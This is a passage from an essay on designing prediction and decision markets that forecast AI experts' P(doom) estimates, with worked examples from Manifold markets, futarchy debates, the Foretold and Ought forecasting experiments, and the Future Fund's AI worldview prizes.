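Turning bins back into an average can also mislead. Another commenter there described an informal poll of 58 people in an AI safety channel at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference. Respondents chose from bins 20 points wide, and the centres of the bins they chose averaged 32%. But about half chose the bottom bin, and the commenter suspected that most of their actual estimates were near zero. Counting everyone in that bin as zero rather than 10% lowers the average to about 27%. People who join a safety channel and answer a poll about doom are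 also likely to be more worried than their colleagues.

A ladder is a set of yes/no contracts on the same number, each of which pays if the number is above a different threshold. *AI doom markets* links to a ladder with two contracts, one on whether Yudkowsky will claim to be more than 50% sure and one on whether he will claim to be more than 90% sure. The "above 90%" contract should never cost more than the "above 50%" contract. If "above 50%" cost 30 cents and "above 90%" cost 35, a trader could buy "yes" on the first and "no" on the second for 95 cents in total, and at least one of them would always pay a dollar.

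Ladders are easy to explain, but people like to answer in round numbers, so the median can land exactly on a round threshold. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* is a market on whether the median in the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI will be above 5%. The median was exactly 5% in both 2022 and 2023, and another 5% would settle the market at "no". With a threshold of 4% or 6%, the outcome would have depended less on whether the median was exactly 5%. One trader also noticed that the description treats the 2022 survey as the latest, so "next" might mean the 2023 survey, whose result was already public. In April 2026 the market still traded at 69%.

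### From a ladder to an average

In Manifold's *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers*, traders bet on whether the median will be above each of five thresholds after someone builds an AI that is better at AI research than the average human researcher working without AI. Doom means extinction or something similarly bad. At some point before the end of 2025, with 15 traders, the prices were 83% for a median above 5%, 74% for above 10%, 60% for above 20%, 18% for above 50% and 10% for above 80%.

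Subtracting each price from the one before it gives the probability that the median falls between the two thresholds. For example, the chance of a median between 20% and 50% was 60% − 18% = 42%. Multiplying each probability by the midpoint of its interval and adding the results gives a rough average. The table shows the results for the early prices and for Manifold's prices in April 2026.

| Researchers' median P(doom) | Midpoint | Chance, early prices | Chance, April 2026 |
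|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 2.5% | 17% | 16% |
| 5% to 10% | 7.5% | 9% | 15% |
| 10% to 20% | 15% | 14% | 44% |
| 20% to 50% | 35% | 42% | 17% |
| 50% to 80% | 65% | 8% | 3% |
| Above 80% | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| Rough average | | 32% | 21% |

The midpoints are a guess. The early prices would imply an average of 22% if every answer fell at the bottom of its interval and 42% if every answer fell at the top. For April 2026, the range is 14% to 27%. The interval from 20% to 50% accounts for much of the early uncertainty, so an extra threshold at 35% would have helped more than the one at 80%.

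I would not read the fall from 32% to 21% as news about AI researchers.

The contract on a median above 20% fell from 60% to 25% while the number of traders on Manifold rose from 15 to 16. The rules leave out which survey will count, how soon it must take place after the AI arrives, and what happens if nobody runs one.

### The average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025

The market *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* had many more traders and quite detailed rules. Its creator would average the 2025 surveys, giving larger samples more weight. Each survey had to ask specifically about extinction caused by AI, and any with major methodological problems would be excluded through discussion or a vote in the comments. If there were no surveys, the market would be void, though the creator might prevent that by questioning people at a conference.

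In April 2025, Manifold's market on the average estimate stood at 20%, with 57 traders. A commenter had already asked whether "average" meant the mean or the median. The description gave the current figure as 5% to 10%, a range of medians, but the survey it linked to had a mean of 14% for extremely bad outcomes and a median of 5%. Traders seem to have been confused as well. At one point in or before 2025, the market on the average was at 20% and a separate Manifold market on researchers' median was at 23%, although the median in the linked survey was far below the mean.

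The creator ran a survey at ICLR, which gave a mean of 18.7% and a median of 10%. In January 2026 the creator ruled that the market would settle on the mean, reasoning that a weighted mean of medians would be odd. This was a fair reading of the description, but the creator made the ruling after the result was known. Someone who had bought "yes" at 20% would lose 1.3 points under the mean and 10 under the median.

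The ruling left other problems. The creator described the survey as one of "p(doom) values", but the rules required a question about extinction. With only 21 respondents, changing one answer from zero to 100% raises the mean by almost five percentage points. It was also unclear which other surveys counted as 2025 surveys. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), published early that year, surveyed 111 AI experts and would have made up 84% of the weighted average if it had qualified. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) appeared in a journal in October, but its 2,778 respondents had answered in 2023. Counting surveys by publication date could therefore have reduced the ICLR survey to less than 1% of the total.

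In February 2026 Manifold still listed the market as unsettled, at 19%.

### A model question

The left column below is the full text of a question that avoids most of these problems, using Bengio as the example.

| Text | Reason |
|---|---|
| What probability will Yoshua Bengio give that AI will kill every human being before 1 January 2100? | This fixes the person, the event and the end date. Extinction is narrower than "doom", but leaves less room for argument. |
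| He should give his overall estimate, after weighing other people's views and without assuming that anyone builds human-level AI. | Hinton has two figures, and assuming human-level AI could have turned Bengio's 20% into 40%. |
| On 1 November 2027 the creator will send him this text, ask for one percentage and publish his reply in full. Only a reply received by 30 November counts. | Traders know when they will get paid and can check his exact words. The market does not depend on what an interviewer happens to ask. |
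| A range of 15 points or less counts as its midpoint. Wider ranges, bounds such as "more than 10%", and numbers that others work out from his words do not count. | Different readers should reach the same result. |
| The possible answers are under 3%, 3% to under 7%, 7% to under 13%, 13% to under 23%, 23% to under 37%, 37% to under 63%, 63% or more, and "no number". Exactly one pays. | The bins have no gaps, and their edges avoid the round numbers that people tend to give. |
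| "No number" pays if he sends no figure that counts by the deadline, for any reason. | This covers death, refusal and silence without a void or an old estimate. |
| The creator will not trade, will answer questions about the rules within a week, and will not change the definition once trading starts. A named third person will decide disputes. | Traders in the 2025 market waited months to learn what "average" meant, and Joern's definition changed after the market opened. |

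The chance traders give each bin, assuming Bengio replies, is its price divided by the total for all bins except "no number". If "no number" trades at 30 cents and the bin from 13% to under 23% trades at 28, traders give a 28/70 = 40% chance that his figure will be in that bin if he replies. As in the Shear market, the figure he gives if he replies could differ from the one he would have given in the cases where he ignores the email. Asking him directly should narrow the difference, because he no longer has to be alarmed enough to bring up the number himself.

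## Adding a condition

The model question for Bengio already has a small condition, since its prices show how likely each answer is if he replies. People often want to add bigger conditions. For example, they may want to know what Bengio would say if the United States and China signed a treaty limiting AI, or what Hinton would say if superintelligence looked less than a year away. There are two ways to build a market for such questions.

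### Returning the stakes

Suppose the treaty has a 10% chance, and traders want to forecast whether Bengio's first estimate after signing will be below 20%. In the usual design, a buyer pays a price p. If there is no treaty, the market is void and the buyer gets p back. If there is a treaty, the contract pays $1 for an estimate below 20% and nothing for a higher one. Write A for the treaty, and q for the trader's probability of a low estimate given the treaty. The expected gain from buying is

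P(A) × (q − p).

The gain is positive whenever q is above p, however unlikely the treaty is, so readers can treat the price as a forecast of what happens if A is true. But the gain shrinks as P(A) falls. At a price of 50 cents, a trader whose q is 60% would expect to make 10 cents if the treaty were certain, a 20% return on the money tied up. With a 10% chance of a treaty, the same trader would expect to make 1 cent, or 2%.

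If the money is locked up for a year and a savings account pays 4%, the trader should stay out. Buying has a higher expected return than the savings account only for someone who thinks the probability is above 70%, and selling only for someone who thinks it is below 30%. The price could therefore stay at 50 cents even if every trader thought the probability was 35%.

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* (2025), from Manifold's newsletter, makes the same complaint, but its numbers don't quite support it. In its example, a trader finds a contract priced at 50% that should be at 80%. The condition has an even chance of being met, and the trader has to wait until about 2030. The expected profit is 15 cents on a 50-cent contract, or 30%. A savings account at 4% pays about 22% over five years, so a risk-neutral trader should take the bet. The complaint would be right if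 the condition had a 10% chance, because the expected profit would then be only 6%.

### Dividing two prices

The other design needs no refunds. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, split a dollar into contracts such as "$1 if war and the US moves troops". For the treaty, one contract pays $1 if there is a treaty, and another pays $1 if there is a treaty *and* Bengio then says less than 20%. If they trade at 10 cents and 5 cents, the conditional probability is 5/10 = 50%. The method also works for averages. A third contract could pay Bengio's figure, as a share of $1, if there is a treaty and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 2.5 cents, traders expect him to say 2.5/10 = 25% on average if there is a treaty.

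Dividing one price by another magnifies small errors when the condition is unlikely. On an exchange that quotes whole cents, prices of 5 cents for the outcome and condition together and 10 cents for the condition alone could imply a conditional probability anywhere from 43% (4.5/10.5) to 58% (5.5/9.5).

Traders can rebuild the refundable bet from these contracts. A trader spends 45 cents on half a "no treaty" contract, which only provides the refund, and 5 cents on one "treaty and below 20%" contract. Without a treaty, they get their 50 cents back. With a treaty, they get $1 if Bengio's estimate is below 20% and nothing otherwise.

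A trader who doesn't need the refund can spend just the 5 cents. If the chance of a low estimate after a treaty is 60%, the contract is worth 6 cents, and the expected return is back to 20%. But the trader will lose the 5 cents 94% of the time, and also has to be right about the chance of a treaty. If the treaty's true chance is 8%, the contract is worth only 4.8 cents, and a trader who is right about Bengio should still expect to lose money.

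Bailey (2025), in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, prefers the second design because traders can take profits early. Say someone spends €50 on a refundable bet at 50% and sells at 75%. The €25 profit exists only if the condition comes true, so the site has to hold it until then. With joint contracts, the same trades return all the trader's cash and leave them with contracts worth €25 if the condition comes true. The trader should be able to sell those contracts for about €2.50 if the condition has a 10% chance, which is a fair measure of what the €25 profit on the refundable bet was worth.

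Bailey also warns that once everyone can see that a condition is unlikely, people may stop bothering to correct the prices that depend on it.

### Ten people on the eve of superintelligence

The most ambitious conditional market on experts' estimates covers ten people. It asks for each person's P(doom) at the moment when Manifold's traders think superintelligence is less than a year away. Its creator, TheAllMemeingEye, defines superintelligence as AI that beats every unenhanced human at any cognitive task, and P(doom) as the probability that misaligned superintelligence wipes out humanity. Manifold showed these prices in 2025:

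| | 12 July 2025 | 30 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 95% | 95% |
| Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten | 63% | 63% |
| Nick Bostrom | 57% | 44% |
| Toby Ord, a philosopher of existential risk | 55% | 55% |
| Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI | 50% | 35% |
| Dario Amodei | 41% | 32% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 41% | 41% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 41% | 50% |
| Sam Altman | 24% | 15% |
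| Yann LeCun | 20% | 10% |

Several things have to happen before anyone gets paid on Hinton's 41% from July, so that figure was not a forecast of what he would say that summer.

The moment must first arrive, and Manifold lists exact requirements for that. Someone must have opened a market on whether superintelligence will exist by a deadline less than a year away, with a definition at least as strict. That market must have at least 50 traders, and its price must have stayed above 50% for most of the past month. A false alarm would meet these requirements, but a superintelligence that took traders by surprise would not. The rules also don't cover what happens if the moment never comes, so stakes could stay locked up indefinitely.

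Fear of extinction could stop the trigger from working. Suppose superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving before the deadline and, if it does, a 40% chance of killing everyone before the trigger market pays. By the formula for the treaty contract in "Choosing what to bet on", that market should trade at 0.6 × 0.6/0.76, or about 47%. This is below the 50% threshold, so the ten estimates would never come due, even though superintelligence was more likely than not to arrive before the deadline.

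Second, the person has to be alive, and Hinton was 77 in July 2025. Third, the person has to answer, or have said something the creator can turn into a number, ideally within the past year. If someone is dead or refuses, their part of the market "may resolve n/a". A commenter noted that Yudkowsky has said he doesn't think P(doom) is a great metric, so he might decline to answer even though he is the most predictable person on the list.

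The probabilities of these conditions multiply. If there is a 50% chance that the moment comes within ten years, an 80% chance that Hinton is then alive and a 50% chance that he gives a usable answer, the bet counts only 20% of the time. A trader who is sure Hinton would say 51% expects to gain two points on a stake of 41, or about 5%, after a wait of up to ten years. This assumes the creator returns the stakes if the moment never comes. With so little to gain, it isn't surprising that three people were priced at exactly 41%, which looks more like light trading than three separate forecasts.

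The condition also means that an expert's estimate can rise on the eve of superintelligence without the expert becoming more pessimistic about the technology. Similarly, Bengio's 20% could have been 40% if he had assumed that human-level AI would arrive. This may partly explain why Amodei's price was above the 10% to 25% he had given in public.

### If anyone is left to settle

Every market on a later estimate is conditional on someone surviving to give it, and a few have rules that state this condition. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, created the Manifold market *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, on whether Yudkowsky will admit that he was wrong. Most of the economy counts as automated once advanced AI systems earn a larger share of world output than human workers do. Yudkowsky then has 24 months to say clearly and publicly that his predictions of doom were incorrect.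 If every human dies in that time, the market is void. On 16 December 2025 it stood at 46%, with 22 traders.

Nobody would collect that refund, so the clause doesn't affect anyone's winnings, but it clarifies what the price means. A trader who is 90% sure that automation will kill everyone and a trader who thinks the danger is negligible can both accept 46%, since they may agree about how Yudkowsky would behave in a world that survived. The price therefore carries almost no information about the danger. If Yudkowsky dies in an accident before making a statement, the market settles at "no" instead of giving a refund, as if he had refused to admit a mistake.

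The user bleepbloop tried to avoid the survival problem by asking about the past. In Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign*, a panel of experts in 2100, if humanity survives, will estimate how likely it was to survive from 1 January 2024 to 1 January 2100. The experts will answer with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Its parameters are α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). Each observed success adds one to α, and each failure adds one to β.

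The experts will already have seen one success, because they are alive. The market therefore pays on their median α minus one, and a companion market pays on β. If they give α = 9 and β = 3, they imply that survival had a 75% chance. Removing the extra success lowers this to 8/11, or 73%, so the risk of not surviving was 27% instead of 25%.

This correction is exact if the experts have learned nothing relevant except that humanity survived. But they will probably also know a lot about why it survived, and subtracting one from α does not correct for that knowledge. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be easy to control, with a 2% risk of extinction, or hard to control, with a 50% risk. The overall risk today is 26%. By 2100, the experts will know which it was. Experts are more likely to survive if AI is easy to control, so their average answer across the futures in which they survive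 is 18%. Experts who know the answer well will give a narrow distribution with a large α, and subtracting one from it will barely change the result.

Another problem is that the question had no traders at some point in 2024 or 2025, which is understandable for a bet that pays out in 2100.

### A condition is not a cause

Suppose an AI company writes a safety report and wants to know whether reading it would change a sceptical expert's mind. The expert's P(doom) is now 20%. Over the next six months, other research will either lower it to 10% or raise it to 30%, with equal probability. The report is weak, and reading it raises anyone's P(doom) by five percentage points. The expert will agree to review it only if they have already begun to think the danger is overstated.

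| The expert by then | Without the report | After reading it | Agrees to read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed (50%) | 10% | 15% | Yes |
| Worried (50%) | 30% | 35% | No |

A market that counts only if the expert reads the report should trade at 15%, and one that counts only if the expert doesn't read it should trade at 30%. Both prices are accurate forecasts, but the company would be wrong to announce on that basis that its report is expected to halve the expert's P(doom). If a coin flip had decided whether the expert read the report, the average P(doom) would have been 25% with the report and 20% without it, so reading the report raises the estimate on average.

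Statisticians write P(B | A) for the chance of B when we *observe* A, and P(B | do(A)) for the chance of B when we *make* A happen. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the pseudonymous Anders_H, pointed out that conditional markets give the first number, but people making decisions need the second. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), by the blogger Dynomight, gives an example close to the safety report. Scott Alexander had suggested using markets to predict which banned commenters he would reinstate if he read their appeals. Suppose an assistant forwards him only the appeals with at least an 80% chance of success. Dynomight concludes that every appeal, however bad, will trade at 80% or more, because bets on the bad ones will be void. A reader objected that some traders may know more than the assistant, and would sell at 79% if they knew an appeal would fail.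 The objection seems right for individual appeals, but the ones that get read will still succeed at least 80% of the time, and their success rate reveals little about the rest.

Betting further ahead does not remove the problem. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) gives the example of betting on Tesla's share price in six months if the board fires Elon Musk next week. The later share price can't cause the firing, but the firing might reveal that the chair has come to hate Musk and will damage the company to hurt him. The price could therefore be low even if a new chief executive would be an improvement.

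### When the market makes the decision

Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use conditional markets to choose between actions, and he calls governing this way futarchy. An organisation would run one market per action, take the action with the best forecast and void the other markets. Nothing outside the market would then affect the choice, but traders could profit by steering the decision, a new problem that the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified in 2010.

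*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The market puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays experts using a scoring rule, a formula that compares forecasts with outcomes. Under the rule in this example, moving a forecast from p to your true belief q earns you 2(q − p)² on average.

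If the expert honestly lowers the solar forecast to 1/3, the company picks wind, the solar market is void, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pretends that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The expert loses nothing by lying about wind, because nobody checks that forecast.

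The remedy is to give every action some chance of being taken and divide each payment by that chance. Suppose the company takes the leading option 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, so it multiplies the payment by 20 when it takes the unlikely option. The honest expert now expects 0.05 × 20 × 2/9 = 2/9 from solar, even though wind is in the lead. Pretending that wind has no chance would lower the expert's expected payment by 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32, whichever option is ahead, so the expert no longer gains by lying.

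Chen and colleagues compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who can grade only one exam question per student. Students will prepare for every question only if each one might be graded and those less likely to be graded count for more. The paper also proves that every action must have some chance of being taken, because an expert loses nothing by being wrong about an action that has none, whatever the payment formula. The result covers experts who care only about the payment for their current forecast. An expert who plans to trade again could still profit by misleading others and then correcting them.

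Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, show that the worst-case loss for the sponsor, who pays the traders, grows without limit as the chance of choosing the least likely action approaches zero. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, proposes insurance that would pass this risk to a third party. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adapts the scheme to contracts that people can buy and sell, and notes that traders don't need to know the exact probabilities as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen.

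### Dynomight and Hanson

Dynomight's 2025 argument uses an example in which conditional markets can favor the worse option even though no one lies. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Each coin has its own market, and the coin with the higher price at the end is flipped. Its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads, and trades in the other market are refunded. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but a contract on coin B is worth more. If other traders find out that B always lands tails, its price will fall below A's and the buyer will get a refund. If they find out that B always lands heads, the contract will pay $1.

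Bailey ran this on Manifold and promised to reveal the truth about coin B 24 hours before the market closed. Traders pushed coin B to about 90%. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), accepts the result but blames the order of events: traders set a price, then new information arrives, then someone decides. The prices were fine at the close, after the reveal.

In Dynomight's second version, the bias can last until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market settles immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about coin B comes out, so there is an even chance that the coin is flipped before anyone knows the truth. If B leads until the truth is out, its market counts 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 79.5% of the time and pays $1 in 59% of all cases. The break-even price is therefore 59/79.5, or 74 cents, well above coin A's 60 cents. Hanson agrees that the bias is large here too,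 and would avoid it by running a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

Hanson argues more generally in *Decision Selection Bias* that the price can mislead only if the decision uses information that the price does not contain, so insiders should be allowed to trade and everyone should know when the decision will happen. He thinks the bias seldom changes which option the prices favour. This defence seems reasonable when a board follows a market on a fixed date. It helps much less with the safety report, because the information that matters is the expert's own state of mind, and an expert who traded on it would be betting on a number they choose.

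### Flipping a coin

If the condition is chosen at random, whether the review happens doesn't depend on the expert's mood. Choosing at random would be reckless for a no-fly zone over Ukraine, one of Dynomight's examples, but for a report the worst outcome is a wasted fee. If a review costs $5,000 and the creator has a 10% chance of paying for one, the expected cost is $500.

The creator can randomise only the invitation, because the expert may still refuse. In the example above, invited experts would average 22.5% (15% if relaxed, 30% if worried) and the others 20%. The gap of 2.5 points is the effect of being invited. Dividing it by the share of invited experts who accept, 50%, gives the effect of the report on those who read it, which is five points.

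People who want to follow the market most of the time can randomise only rarely. Dynomight's version uses a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, all bets are void and the organiser can do anything, including follow the prices. On 20, the bets count and a coin flip determines the decision. Each of the two conditional markets counts 2.5% of the time, so the trader who expected to make 10 cents on 50 now expects to make a quarter of a cent. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise approve. But if the market would approve half of all proposals, only about one rejection in 21 would be random, so the contracts would have to pay out only in those cases to measure anything useful.

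*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes an extreme version of this, in which the decision is made at random 0.1% of the time and all trades are void otherwise. To keep traders interested, the organiser would raise the subsidy 1,000-fold, say from $10,000 to $10 million, and pay an insurer roughly $10,010 to cover it. Commenters replied that traders would have to lock up their own money for a bet that almost never counts. Anyone trying to distort the price would get their stake back 99.9% of the time.

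One commenter suggested a way to reduce the first problem. The organiser runs 1,000 markets and announces that all but one, chosen at random, will be void. Since only one market will count, traders can bet the same dollar in all of them. This could work for a funder with hundreds of experts and reports to choose from.

Dynomight's other proposal keeps more of the useful decisions. In the case of reviews, the creator would always pay for one if the market predicted that it would move the expert's estimate by at least five points. Otherwise, the creator would pay for one only one time in ten and make the bets ten times larger. The expected winnings would then be the same on either side of the threshold, so nobody would gain by pushing the price across it.

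None of this can help with the ten-person market, because no one can decide at random whether superintelligence is a year away. By the time it is, whatever brought it so close will also have changed the experts' minds.

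## Predicting what an expert would conclude after more work

A random draw can also decide which questions an expert researches. Suppose a funder has 100 claims about AI risk, and a trusted researcher needs ten hours to reach a careful verdict on each. The funder asks forecasters to predict the researcher's verdict on all 100, then draws ten at random for the researcher to study. The forecasters' pay depends on how well they predicted those ten verdicts. They don't know which ten will count, so they have a reason to take care over all of them. For the other 90, the funder can use the forecasters' predictions in place of the researcher's verdicts.

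The verdict can arrive within weeks, and it should be better informed than a number given off the cuff.

### Paying for rare checks

The researcher can check only a random sample of the claims without making lying profitable. If an honest forecast maximises expected pay when the researcher checks every claim, it also does when they check one in ten at random, because every possible forecast then earns a tenth as much on average.

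Checking only some of the claims reduces forecasters' incentive to put in effort. Suppose an hour of reading costs a forecaster $30 in lost time and raises the expected bonus on a checked claim from $20 to $60. If the researcher checks every claim, the reading earns the forecaster an extra $40 and is worth doing. If the researcher checks one claim in ten, it earns an extra $4 on average, and the forecaster is better off guessing. Multiplying the bonuses by ten, to $200 for a guess and $600 for a researched forecast, restores the average gain of $40.

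If the researcher checks a claim with probability p and the scoring rule would normally pay S, the forecaster should get S/p if the researcher checks it and nothing otherwise. The average payment is then p × S/p = S. Decision markets that choose an action at random use the same correction.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, work out how rare the checks can be. If c is the cost of the effort, H the expected bonus on a checked claim after doing the work, and L the best expected bonus without it, the lowest workable probability is

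p = c/(H − L).

With bonuses of $20 and $60, the researcher would have to check 30/40 = 75% of the claims. With $200 and $600, 7.5% is enough. The paper's main example is a class in which students grade each other's essays and teaching assistants re-mark a few. Gao and colleagues prove that, in the schemes they examined, also paying students for agreeing with one another would require at least as many checks, because students can agree by grading on something easy to see, such as an essay's length.

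Money still limits the number of claims, though the researcher's time no longer does. Forecasts on 1,000 claims cost ten times as much as forecasts on 100, even if the researcher still studies only ten. Very rare checks also make the pay unpredictable. With a 1% chance of a check, the careful forecaster in the example would get about $6,000 for one claim in a hundred and nothing for the rest. That may deter someone who forecasts only five claims, though someone who forecasts hundreds can accept it.

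Letting the researcher pick the predictions that look most doubtful would catch more mistakes per hour, but forecasters would then concentrate on the claims they expected the researcher to pick. The funder can instead announce different probabilities of a check for different claims. If checked, an important claim with a 50% chance of a check would pay double the normal bonus, and a minor one with a 5% chance would pay 20 times the normal bonus.

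### The Foretold experiment

In 2019 the team behind Foretold, an online forecasting platform, tried this with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for blog posts that judge a book's reliability by checking some of its claims. She took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe, and added a question about the whole book's reliability. One claim was that pre-industrial Britain's legal climate favoured industrialisation more than continental Europe's did. She rated each claim's importance from 1 to 10 and spent three minutes on a first estimate. Her estimates were usually distributions showing what probability she expected to assign after ten more hours of research.

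Nineteen forecasters then predicted what Van Nostrand would say about the claims after about 45 minutes of research on each. They came mostly from effective altruism events and other forecasting sites, and some had records comparable to those of superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on short-range questions. Each received a base payment plus a bonus for beating the group's combined forecast. Van Nostrand spent six hours researching eight randomly drawn claims. Because she checked most of the claims, the experiment could show whether forecasters can predict her verdicts, but it could show little about whether they would keep working if checks were rare.

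The team measured accuracy with a logarithmic scoring rule, which takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect score is zero. The combined forecast averaged about −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's priors averaged about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event 5%.

The team later repeated the exercise with crowdworkers from the recruitment site Positly, who were paid about $15 an hour and also scored about −4. The contrast between the two groups is tentative, because the crowdworkers put in less effort and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped for roughly 80% to 90% of the experiment.

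The 19 forecasters cost about 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand directly, counting everyone's time except the organisers'. In *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the organisers estimate that a dollar spent on the forecasters brought about 73% of the benefit of a dollar spent on her. Together, these figures imply that the forecasters supplied about 0.73 × 1.2 = 88% of the information she did. A funder who could hire her for more hours would therefore have got better value by doing so.

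The method makes more sense when the expert can't work more hours, or when it uses fewer forecasters. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question, so two forecasters might have supplied more than half of the benefit. If all 19 forecasters cost the same, two would have cost about 13% as much as Van Nostrand. A reader would have done worse to adopt the crowdworkers' average answers than to keep Van Nostrand's three-minute priors.

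The organisers call the project an exploration and changed several things along the way. For example, they doubled the payments after seeing the results because their formula had been too harsh. In two earlier pilots, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, forecasters had predicted Van Nostrand's verdicts poorly.

A more serious problem is that she read the forecasters' comments before judging each claim. The organisers had removed the predictions and opinions but left in the sources, so she and the forecasters drew partly on the same evidence. That would bring her verdicts closer to their forecasts even if the evidence was one-sided.

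Van Nostrand also spent three extra hours on each of two claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and answered again. Her answers were highly consistent, which is reassuring for anyone betting on them, but they could still be wrong. The calculation of benefits assumed that she was unbiased.

### Predicting Rohin Shah

In July 2020 Ought, an organisation that studied ways to delegate reasoning, ran a competition on a question much closer to P(doom). Rohin Shah, then an AI safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, imagined talking every year to 2,000 top AI researchers, half from industry and half from universities. The question was when most of those working toward general AI would understand the main safety concerns and agree that nobody should build superintelligent AI before solving them.

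Shah spent about 30 minutes on a prior and promised to spend another two to five hours revising it after reading what people had written. Ought offered a $200 gift card for the best prediction of his revised distribution, and another for a commenter chosen by lottery, with better odds for those who had changed his mind more.

Shah's probability that a majority already agreed rose from 0.1% to 3%, and his probability that a majority would agree only after 2100 or never rose from 35% to 40%. His probability for the years in between fell from about 65% to 57%. Ought described the new forecast as slightly more optimistic and more uncertain.

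Ethan Perez won the prediction prize by adjusting Shah's prior, which did not require an opinion on when AI researchers would change their minds. He quadrupled the probability for 2020–2022, raised it by 20% for 2023–2032 and by 15% for 2033–2040, and cut the rest by 10%, then rescaled the total to 100%. He assumed that Shah would not change his estimate much, and based the size of each adjustment on the number of comments and their upvotes. He lowered the probability for the years after 2100, which Shah raised, but the other entrants lowered it even more.

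Ought imagined that in real use Shah would do the full revision for one question in ten. For the rest, he would skim the main arguments and adopt the predicted answer. A $200 prize would then have to become $2,000 on the question he revised to give forecasters the same incentive to work on every question.

In a similar attempt that summer, on Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020), 23 people predicted a named researcher's informed estimate of how much computing power the largest AI training run before 2030 would use. Metaculus settled the question as "ambiguous", so their predictions could not be scored.

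### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered far more money to anyone who published an analysis that moved the fund's estimates past certain thresholds. The starting estimates were the personal probabilities of Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund and described them as odds at which he would be willing to bet either way.

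| Claim | Starting estimate | Prize of $500,000 | Prize of $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe through loss of control, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| General AI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| General AI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

Unlike the Foretold experiment, which paid forecasters for predicting a judgment, this contest paid entrants for changing one. Someone who thought 15% was about right could not win the largest prizes, although the fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on one of the questions and $200,000 for a standard critique. A false but persuasive argument would earn as much as a sound one. Entrants also had to get noticed, since the fund did not plan to read everything and would rely partly on other people to flag the best work.

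The thresholds also favoured sceptics. Suppose Beckstead had consistent beliefs and was sure to end up at either 7% or 35%. If u is the chance that he ends up at 35%, then 35u + 7(1 − u) must equal his current estimate of 15, so u = 8/28, or about 29%. He would be two and a half times as likely to end up at 7% as at 35%. With equal prizes for both, an author with no strong opinion would do better to argue for a lower risk.

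The fund had already put tens of millions of dollars into AI, and Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt that it would admit a mistake. A panel of superforecasters would therefore review some of the most popular entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entry one of the largest prizes, the entry's author would get at least $200,000. The panel could correct for the fund's stubbornness or self-interest, but its members had no record of accuracy on questions about events decades away.

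FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the fund's staff resigned before the contest closed. Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety work, ran a smaller replacement in 2023 without the numerical thresholds. Its judges rewarded essays that informed their thinking, whether by changing an estimate or just clarifying a concept. The judges' own probabilities of catastrophe, if general AI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to 50%, so a single threshold would have made little sense.

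Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 entries and six winners, who shared $225,000. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's post on interest rates won one of the two first prizes. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, whose results it considered the best recent challenge to its views. When a reader asked how much the judges had changed their minds, Schukraft replied that the winning essays had not collectively moved their views "a ton". A forecaster could probably have done well by predicting that the judges' views would not change, without reading the essays.

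### AI forecasters and AI judges

The human forecasters in the Foretold experiment cost more than the expert they were predicting, but AI forecasters could cost less. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, in May 2026 general-purpose models were approaching the accuracy of Metaculus' combined community forecast, though they were still far behind its professional forecasters. That comparison left out systems built specially for forecasting. If an AI can produce a reasonable forecast for a few cents, a funder could have it assess thousands of claims and save the human forecasters and the expert for the difficult ones.

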